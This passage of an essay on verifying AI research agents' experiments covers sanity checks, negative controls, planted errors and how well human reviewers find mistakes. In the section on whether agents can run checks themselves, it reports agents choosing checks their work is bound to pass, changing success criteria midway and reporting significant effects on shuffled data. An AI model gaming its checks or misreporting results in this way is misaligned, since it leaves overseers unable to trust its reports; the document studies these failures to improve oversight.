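- Agent A found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower and a p-value of 0.0006.
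- Agent B found a change of +0.0005 points per single unit, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060 and a p-value of 0.855.

The contradiction largely disappears when both results use the same units. Per 10 units, agent B's interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes agent A's estimate of −0.045. Agent B's data are compatible with both no link and the link agent A found, so reading the result as "no association" is the first kind of overclaiming described above. The effect agent A estimated is also tiny, at less than a quarter of a point for a difference of 50 units.

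The prompts also accounted for much of the result. Agent A had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, body mass and smoking, while agent B had to ignore the survey's design in its main analysis and adjust for little more than age and sex. Each agent could try one more analysis if the first didn't give the intended answer. The demonstration shows that an agent will carry out a slanted plan competently, but it doesn't show how often agents slant their own plans.

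The proposal has a statistical weakness, because a determined critic can wrongly refute a true claim, much as a determined advocate can find support for a false one. If 20 independent attacks each have a 5% chance of wrongly defeating a true claim, 64% of true claims will fail at least one. Agent B was in effect such a critic, and its weaker analysis could have "refuted" a real link. Someone has to decide in advance which attacks are fair and how much weight to give a failure.

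POPPER, an earlier agent system that Fa and Culjak cite as evidence that their idea is feasible, deals with part of this problem. It runs a sequence of refutation tests and combines the results in a way that controls the overall false positive rate. It validated hypotheses about as well as biologists with doctorates in data analysis, in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and further tests on the same data may share the same flaw. For example, if richer people both take more vitamin D and suffer less depression, reanalyzing a survey that measured income badly won't show whether vitamin D itself makes a difference.

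Fa and Culjak accept this limit. They think agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and they expect automated laboratories to run those experiments eventually. In machine learning, a colleague who doubts the 64.5% figure can have a second agent repeat the test that afternoon with five new seeds and 1,000 fresh questions.

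## Sanity checks, negative controls and known-answer tests

A second run with new seeds and fresh questions guards against luck, but it still has any bug in the agent's code and any unfairness in the comparison. To find those, a checker can alter the experiment so that she knows in advance what should happen. For example, she can predict roughly what a model should score when its test questions are blank, even though nobody knows whether the new training method raises accuracy.

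A sanity check is a quick test that every sound experiment must pass. A negative control is a version of the experiment in which the effect should disappear. A known-answer test runs the method on a case whose correct result the checker already knows.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a negative control in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions, which had to be an error in the analyses because the fish was dead.

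| Check | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | Something in the code, data or set-up is broken | Every fault that the check doesn't touch |
| Negative control | Something other than the claimed cause produces at least part of the effect | Whether the effect comes from the claimed cause or from something else that the control also removed |
| Known-answer test | The method gives wrong answers in at least some cases | Whether the method works on other cases |

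All this assumes that the check itself is sound, and several of the checks below turned out to have faults of their own.

### Sanity checks on training code

Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, lists several sanity checks that need very little computing.

One sanity check is to compare the starting loss with its theoretical value. A model with random weights should give each of the n possible answers about the same probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it should start near −ln(1/n), which is 1.39 for four possible answers and 2.30 for ten. A much lower value suggests that the answers are leaking into the inputs, and a much higher one suggests bad starting settings or a wrongly calculated loss. Most agents start from a model that already has some training, so they have no such theoretical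 value to compare against. But if two methods start from the same model and use the same loss, their first loss on the same examples should be identical.

Another check is to overfit a single batch. The researcher trains the model on a handful of examples, as few as two, until it memorises them. The loss should fall to its lowest possible value, and every prediction should match its label. If this doesn't happen, there is a bug, and a longer run would be a waste. Two examples may not include the long or awkward texts that cause problems, so it is worth repeating the check with about a thousand realistic ones.

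The researcher can also train the model with every input set to zero. It should do worse than with real inputs, and if it doesn't, the model is not using them. To test whether the code mixes information between examples, she can make the loss depend on only one example's output. Only that example's input should then have a nonzero gradient.

The overfitting check proves little, because a network can pass it even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training photo in a standard ten-class collection. Their network still reached 100% accuracy on the training photos, but only 9.78% on the test photos, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% and 85.75%. Networks also memorised images made of random pixels. On a collection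 of a million images in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

Training accuracy was therefore the same whether or not there was anything to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this experiment shows a network's architecture alone can't explain why it does well on new data. The experiment does not show that networks can only memorise. A model can pass the overfitting check with misaligned labels, because it will memorise wrong labels too.

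### Making the effect vanish

Shuffled labels also make a good negative control. The researcher shuffles them, runs the whole experiment and checks that the test score is no better than chance.

A researcher who shuffles the labels too late can miss a data leak. In the earlier example of leakage, the researcher copied the records of ill people before splitting her data. If she shuffles the labels before doing anything else, a model that memorises records will still find nearly everyone labelled ill in the test data, and its high score will expose the leak. If she shuffles after making the copies, copies of the same record get different labels, so the score falls to chance and she misses the leak.

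Scrambling the input is a similar check. For a multiple-choice test, the researcher can jumble the words of each question, or delete the question and leave only the answer options. A model that still scores well must be recalling the test or using clues in the options.

The most direct control for a claim is to replace the component that supposedly causes the gain with a dummy, while keeping the data, training time and tuning the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case from reinforcement learning in which a program rewarded a model for correct answers. This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, by 29.1 points on the MATH-500 test. When researchers gave the rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points, so nearly three-quarters of the gain did not require the rewards to be correct.

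The control ruled out the obvious explanation for most of the gain, but researchers still disagree about what caused it. The gain largely disappeared on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and attributes the gain to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers think a detail of the training procedure strengthened habits the model already had.

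### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

Negative controls have cast particular doubt on methods meant to explain what a model has learned. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. They also trained models on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a model has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

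"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the model was randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. The maps that failed looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced strikingly similar pictures.

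*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test, using images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed, so its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of images.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a similar control for probes, which are small models trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a larger model's internal activity. High accuracy might mean that the larger model represents the property, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its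 accuracy on the random one its selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (linear) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| More complex (one hidden layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the complex one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

This control also assumes that the larger model's activity contains nothing that helps with random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because a new kind of probe scored 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it learned little itself. A good control has to match the rival explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers worried that their probes were detecting only how far a model had got through its reasoning, so they shuffled the labels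 among states at the same position. This kept the clue about position and removed everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control.

### Shuffled data and dummy treatments for agents

The same controls work on an agent's whole analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times, with small changes in wording or labelling that shouldn't affect the answer. It also analysed 100 copies in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns.

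The researchers accepted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 20%. Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one of these checks, but in five of them the agent's average answer was already "no". In the sixth, about class sizes in Californian schools, the average answer was positive (55.8), but the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped by 28%.

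More worryingly, a single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship, because it either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

Gunsilius and colleagues created dummy treatments in data from three published economics experiments, either by shuffling who had received the treatment or by inventing a treatment that never took place. When asked for a compelling finding, an agent running GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets. This is a stronger warning than their results on simulated data, because real data have the quirks an agent would meet in practice.

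### Known answers, hidden and planted

A known-answer test can cover an entire research team. The LIGO and Virgo observatories look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time. In 2010, when nobody had yet detected these waves directly, the analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. The number of fakes, possibly zero, went into a sealed envelope.

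A strong signal that appeared on 16 September 2010 was fake, but the teams did not learn this until they opened an envelope in March 2011. According to LIGO, they had calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They had also alerted telescopes, written a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce.

The analysts had passed the test, but with two apparent mistakes. They had placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and identified it as two black holes instead of a black hole and a neutron star. Both mistakes arose because the colleagues who planted the fake signal had used old software with an outdated signal model and a sign error. Once the analysts allowed for these problems, their methods recovered the right values. The exercise showed that the team could find a strong signal of this kind, but one success is little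 evidence of how well they would detect weaker signals or how often they would mistake noise for a discovery.

A researcher can do something similar on a small scale by adding an effect of known size to data that contain none and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Repeating this with smaller effects shows the smallest effect the analysis can detect, and repeating it with no added effect shows how often the analysis gives a false positive. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a job programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. Their agent reported a significant result on all 99 datasets, but in 12 of them the result concerned an outcome that the programme did not affect. When the effect was 9.6 points, this happened only once.

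*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) combined a known-answer test with a negative control. Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. For the known-answer test, the researchers built artificial activity from 3,200 known features and tested four types of autoencoder. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, which would normally count as success, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. For the negative control, the researchers used real models and fixed key parts of the autoencoders at random values or held them close to random. These versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability.

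Published results can serve as known answers. Before trying to improve on a method, an agent can reproduce its published score. If it can't, something is wrong with its set-up or with the published result, and either would distort the comparison. *Scientist World* (2026) turns papers into such tasks and measures each agent's improvement over the reproduced result instead of the reported number. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover published findings about machine learning. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall and precision. The agents used models from the GPT-5 generation, and newer models would probably do better.

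An agent may also pass by remembering the published answer. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, avoids this by altering the laws of physics. In one simulated world, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent has to work out the law from data. The results are preliminary, covering only 22 of 60 planned trials. In the 20 trials with altered laws, the agent's law predicted new data well in eight but was correct in only five. For air resistance, all five of its laws predicted well, but only one was correct. In one of these trials, the agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar value of 1 because that was simpler. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the right mechanism. Chauhan also found that one simulated world contained an unintended regularity,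 which the agent kept discovering.

### What a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a passed check should change a checker's mind. Suppose that 40% of experiments like this one have a serious flaw, and that a check fails 60% of flawed experiments and 5% of sound ones. These figures are only illustrative. After one pass, the chance of a flaw is

(0.40 × 0.40) / (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

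The table applies the same rule to 1,000 experiments.

| Outcome | Flawed experiments | Sound experiments | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Fails one check | 240 | 30 | 89% |
| Passes one check | 160 | 570 | 22% |
| Passes two independent checks | 64 | 542 | 11% |
| Passes two checks that miss the same flaws | 160 | 542 | 23% |

One failure is much more informative than one pass. A second pass halves the remaining risk, but only if the second check can catch flaws that the first one missed. If both checks miss the same flaws, a second pass slightly raises the chance of a flaw, because the second check wrongly fails a few more sound experiments and catches no more flawed ones.

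Comparing the starting loss with its expected value and overfitting a single batch both test the training code, so passing both gives little more assurance than passing one. Neither would reveal a weak baseline. A checker with time for two checks should choose two that can detect different faults.

### A checklist for the gain from 62.0% to 64.5%

The colleague who doubts the new training method can work through these tests in order. The first four need no training, and any failure is a reason to find the cause before going on.

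1. **Count the saved answers.** Each file should contain 1,000 answers, with 620 correct for the baseline and 645 for the new method.
2. **Test the scoring program.** The answer key should score 100%. If the questions have four options each, the same key in shuffled order should score about 25%.
3. **Read complete examples.** She reads the full input and output for 20 of the 151 questions on which the methods disagree, looking for wrong markers, cut-off answers and correct answers that the program marked as wrong.
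4. **Delete the questions.** With only the answer options to go on, both models should fall to nearly 25%. If the new one keeps its lead, the lead doesn't come from answering the questions better.
5. **Reproduce the baseline.** She trains it from its published instructions and checks that it reaches its published score elsewhere and about 62.0% here. If the agent wrote new training code, she overfits a small batch with that code first.
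6. **Replace the new ingredient with a dummy.** She trains five seeds with the ingredient and five with the dummy, keeping everything else equal. If both average 64.5%, the ingredient did nothing.

The last test takes the most computing, but it is the only one that addresses the claim itself.

### Can agents run the checks themselves?

An agent can carry out every step on that list, and some research teams already require it. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), agents wrote the analysis scripts, but each script had to give the right answer on positive and negative controls before anyone used it on the results. The researchers also set the plan for every experiment in advance. These safeguards caught two errors, including a statistic that counted decisions to shoot made without ammunition.

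Such safeguards are still unusual. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that few research agents check whether an experiment's design can settle the question. An agent that chooses its own checks may also choose one that its work is bound to pass. Claude Fable 5 did this when it compared its finished runs with the launch script instead of the plan. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that an agent may change the criteria for success partway through. This is hard to detect afterwards because the same agent runs the experiment and reports on it.

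An agent also can't be relied on to say how reliable its result is. Rewolinski and colleagues asked a supervising agent how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated at only 0.34 with what happened on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

When no one but the agent sees a failed check, the agent decides how to respond. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which a program rejects unsound work and the agent must keep working until the program accepts the work or the agent runs out of steps. Two-thirds of the rejections in 36 runs concerned selective results, typically a draft that presented a non-significant analysis as a finding. The agent can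 satisfy the program honestly by reporting a negative result, but it could also keep changing the draft until the program no longer detects the problem.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an agent reworks all 270 experiments that fail the check until they pass. If it repairs every flaw in them, 160 of the 1,000 experiments remain flawed, or 16%, compared with 22% after an ordinary pass. If it only finds ways to pass, 400 remain flawed and the check has achieved nothing. The agent has to repair about three-quarters of the flaws it is told about for its passes to be as reliable as passes on a check it never saw.

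A checker can avoid relying on that by holding back at least one check, such as the dummy ingredient, and running it once at the end, as she would with test data. The agent may run the other checks as often as it likes while it works, but every failure goes into a log that it can't edit. The sealed envelope at LIGO and Virgo had the same advantage, because the analysts could not adjust their search to fit a signal they didn't know was there.

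## How well people find errors

LIGO and Virgo tested whether their analysts could find a planted signal. Medical journals have tested their referees similarly, by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees mention. The results cast doubt on premise 4, that trained people can find the errors.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference.

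In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers at an emergency medicine journal a report of an invented drug trial with ten major errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The second figure is more worrying, because readers can check whether conclusions follow from results without code or logs.

Later trials gave similar results. *Keep calm and carry on* describes one in which more than 400 reviewers read each of three papers. Each paper had nine major errors, and reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of them on average. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that reviewers in controlled trials find between a quarter and a third of planted errors.

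Several reviewers find more errors than one. If each independently found a quarter of the errors, three would find 58% between them and eight would find 90%. In practice, reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the gain is smaller.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Nobody can calculate what share of a real paper's errors a reviewer found, because the total is unknown. Researchers can solve this by planting a known number of errors, but doing so creates other problems.

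A reviewer may stop looking for errors once she has seen enough to reject the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment (probably Godlee's) with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. The other five would count as missed. But stopping early after deciding to reject can't explain why the 15 reviewers in Baxt's trial who recommended publication found only 17% of the major errors.

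Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Changing a number in a finished paper often creates a contradiction with the rest of the text, whereas a silent bug can leave the whole paper consistent. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors he had planted in ten psychology papers, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how such a set compares with the errors in real papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which he had made by deleting information.

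*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real faults, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Reviewers find planted errors at a similar rate, so planted errors are probably not wildly unrealistic, at least for faults that are visible in the text.

### The AI Replication Games

The referees in these trials only read the papers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested researchers who also had the data and code. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science article, look for coding errors and propose two further analyses to test the findings.

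Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves. The organisers counted an error as major if it could affect the claim being tested.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
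| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. The difference in major errors between human-only and AI-assisted teams is borderline significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) and clearer after adjusting for the event, the software and the team's seniority (p = 0.006).

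The organisers already knew of errors in some of the papers, and teams missed 85% of them on average. AI-led teams did worst, but the adjusted differences imply that human-only teams also missed nearly 80%. Their counts of major errors varied widely. The standard deviation was 2.6, larger than the average, so a few teams found many and others found few or none.

The AI-led results are out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun published analyses, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. Its maintainers then announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents can also do this in social science, the field that the games covered. But rerunning code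 differs from finding mistakes in it, and no later round of the games seems to have compared people with and without a newer model.

### Automation bias

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. This may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. However, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than those that used it more, whereas over-reliance would predict the opposite. That difference could have been due to chance. Another possible explanation for the AI-assisted teams' lower count is that writing prompts took time that the human-only teams spent reading code.

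An experiment in pathology, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024), isolates the bias better. In it, 28 trained specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the study also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which specialists abandoned a correct estimate because of bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make people rely more heavily on the bad advice.

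Those specialists had their own estimates to defend, whereas someone who opens an agent's report usually reads the agent's conclusion before forming her own view. She is also likely to question the twentieth well-written report of the day less than the first. The pathology result suggests that writing down her own conclusion first would not fully protect her from being swayed by the agent's.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates this experiment as strong evidence but notes that it concerns pathology, not software review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey-based study of AI-written code, still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as topics for controlled experiments. The size of the effect on people who check agents' research is therefore unknown.

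### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, the volunteers gave up each search sooner.

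Checkers don't have this problem with most agents yet, because the agents' reports contain so many errors. It may arise with the best agents. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity items in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, so someone checking its papers item by item would find a failure in about one item in 50.

If the same miss rates applied to research reports, the effect on 1,000 reports would be as follows.

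| Flawed reports | Share missed | Flawed reports that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

With better AI agents, fewer bad results would be accepted, even if the person checking them became less attentive. But her approval would add less assurance, and she would have little chance to notice her own decline because she would rarely see an error. Airport security addresses this problem by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that screeners see. A research group could likewise plant a few errors in its agents' reports, which would also let it measure how many its checkers find.

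The tendency to stop sooner probably carries over to auditing experiments, but the exact percentages won't, because looking for a tool in a picture takes seconds and an audit can take days.

### Experts auditing agents' research

*DiscoveryAgent* reports one of the few experiments on people auditing an agent-written paper. The researchers planted misstatements of the results in the agent's paper and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's complete records and an AI audit agent that could search them and answer questions.

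In the first group, one person found one planted error and the others found none, for an average of 0.25 each. The second group averaged 3.50 each. Only 1 of the 21 problems the first group reported matched a planted error, compared with 14 of the second group's 33. Some of the unmatched reports may have identified real errors in the paper that nobody planted.

This evidence is preliminary because each group had four people and the system's own builders ran the test. The second group also had both the records and the assistant, so the experiment can't separate the value of one from the value of the other. At least one participant challenged the audit agent when it reported a numerical inconsistency. The participant pointed to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim.

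### No access, no time or no skill

A checker can miss an error because she lacks the artifacts, lacks the time to examine them, or wouldn't recognise the error if she saw it. Training mainly addresses the last problem.

*(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that peer reviewers seldom have the data or code, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis. This may fully explain why they miss misattributed numbers and silent bugs, and Luo and colleagues found that logs and code greatly improved even a language model's audits. But lack of access can't explain the errors that reviewers missed in Godlee's and Baxt's trials, because those errors were in the manuscript itself. The *DiscoveryAgent* participants who had the code still found almost nothing in an hour.

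Lack of time explains more of the errors people miss. According to Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and few referees put in that much unpaid work. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert called the human reviewers very good and thought the AI did better only at checking the code. Although this is a single comment, the reviewers it describes were capable and probably never opened the files.

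Agents make the shortage much worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 potential papers. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they expect a full review to take months.

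The AI Replication Games are the best evidence that skill matters too. Teams had the data and code, and the human-only teams that reproduced the results took 82 minutes on average, which left more than five hours for the other tasks. They still missed most of the known errors. They may have missed some through lack of effort, since teams could leave early and the only reward, co-authorship, did not depend on how well they did. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports more direct evidence from a randomised trial, in which adding a methods expert to the reviewers improved the final papers. However, the trial measured the quality of the papers rather than the errors found, and an extra reviewer adds reviewing time as well as expertise.

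Sometimes finding an error requires knowledge of the subject. In a genetics project, *DiscoveryAgent* had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose by duplication of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as paralogs. A biologist would see at once that these groups make no sense, but a careful programmer could miss the error because the code does exactly what it appears to do.

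A checker finds an error only if all three conditions hold for it, so their effects multiply. Suppose she has the evidence for half of the errors, has time to examine half of that evidence and recognises half of the errors she examines. She finds 12.5% of the errors. If training raises the share she recognises to 80%, she finds 20%. If she also receives all the artifacts, she finds 40%, and with enough time to examine everything, she finds 80%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why training alone may produce disappointing results even when lack of skill is a real constraint.

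### Are people simply poor checkers?

The pessimistic case is that reviewers have missed most errors in repeated trials since the 1990s, that teams with data and code also missed most of them, and that people are less careful when machine output is polished or errors are rare. On this view, premise 4 is false, and a research group that relies on human checkers is fooling itself.

The usual reply is that most of these trials tested quick reading by unpaid volunteers rather than hands-on auditing. *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026) reports on slower work, a reanalysis of 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Over 85% of the claims were reproducible, but only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in further checks.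 Some of the new analyses may be weaker than the originals, but they exposed fragile results that peer review had let through.

The games are a problem for this reply because they did involve hands-on work. But the organisers could count missed errors only because they had found them in an earlier study, so people can evidently find them. An ordinary team of researchers, however, could not find them in an unfamiliar paper in one day. The true miss rate was probably even higher, because the list doesn't include errors that nobody has found.

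Premise 4 therefore holds for some people who have the artifacts and enough time, but not for trained researchers in general. It is less clear whether training could close that gap. Courses for journal reviewers have produced only small gains, but those trials tested people reading manuscripts. A fairer test would give two groups the same agent's code, logs and data for the same number of hours, and train only one group.

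## Learning to judge experiments without running them

Researchers have always learned to recognise wrong results by producing many of them. A student who accidentally shuffled her labels and spent a week finding out why her model had learned nothing will recognise the same problem for years. Research agents now make most of those mistakes in her place and often fix them before she looks. Training people to check experiments therefore requires a substitute for that experience, and whether one is possible depends on what expert judgement consists of.

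### What the laser builders could not write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words, as a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how. He called this tacit knowledge. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for it in physics by following the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, from the Canadian laboratory that announced it in 1970 to seven British laboratories that wanted one.

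Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Some of the missing knowledge was easy to state once somebody realised it mattered. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. But the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that the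 electrodes needed very precise machining, which one team found impossible. Another team got a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American team got one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

If judging experiments is like building lasers, reading agents' reports won't make anyone a good checker. A novice would have to run experiments herself, alongside someone who already knows how, and every checklist would leave out something important. But the comparison may not hold, because some laboratories withheld details because they were competing, whereas an agent's code sets out nearly every step. Collins also studied people building a laser rather than judging one. Everyone could see whether a laser worked, but a flawed experiment can look exactly like a sound one.

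### Learning from talk alone

Collins later found reasons to be more optimistic. He spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical arguments without having done any of the physics. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, an understanding of a field that comes from long immersion in its experts' conversation without practising it. It wouldn't enable anyone to run an experiment, but they argue that someone who has it can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, and could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses only language.

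*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes an imitation game that tests this. A judge from a group sends questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. When colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, the judges did no better than chance. In a game about gravitational waves, nine physicists compared Collins's answers with those of a real physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

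On this account, a novice who spends a year in meetings where experienced researchers critique agents' results in detail should judge such results about as well as someone who spent the year running experiments.

Ribeiro and Lima disputed this in 2016, arguing that deep understanding depends on practice and that people who have seen the work done understand more than people who have only heard about it. They also pointed out that the game partly measures the judge's skill at thinking of questions. Collins and Evans accept the point about judges but consider the rest of the evidence thin. Their own claim is also hard to test, because a person's success supports it only if she learned purely from talk, and her failure counts against it only if she had every chance to learn.

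A more basic difficulty is that a checker has to notice problems nobody has mentioned, whereas in the imitation game someone else thinks of the questions. In 2000, Collins argued heatedly with the director of LIGO about whether physicists understood the noise in their detectors well enough to build much larger ones. He held his own, but he had taken his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the exchange shows that he could understand and press an objection but doesn't show that he could have found it himself.

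Collins and Evans also limit their claim to individuals. A field's language survives because some people keep doing the work, and they suggest that someone who learned it only through talk would lose it without contact with practitioners. If agents ran every experiment, novices would eventually have no practitioners to learn from.

### What courses for reviewers have achieved

The most direct attempt to teach people to find errors was a trial at the *BMJ*. Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training, then sent them papers with nine major errors planted in them. The two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Trained reviewers thus found over 40% more errors, but still missed two-thirds of them. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.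 In a 2008 paper on which errors reviewers detect, the team again described the effects of training as small.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four other trials, with 616 reviewers, and found that training did not improve the quality of reviews. The results varied a lot between trials, so a moderate benefit is still possible. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews.

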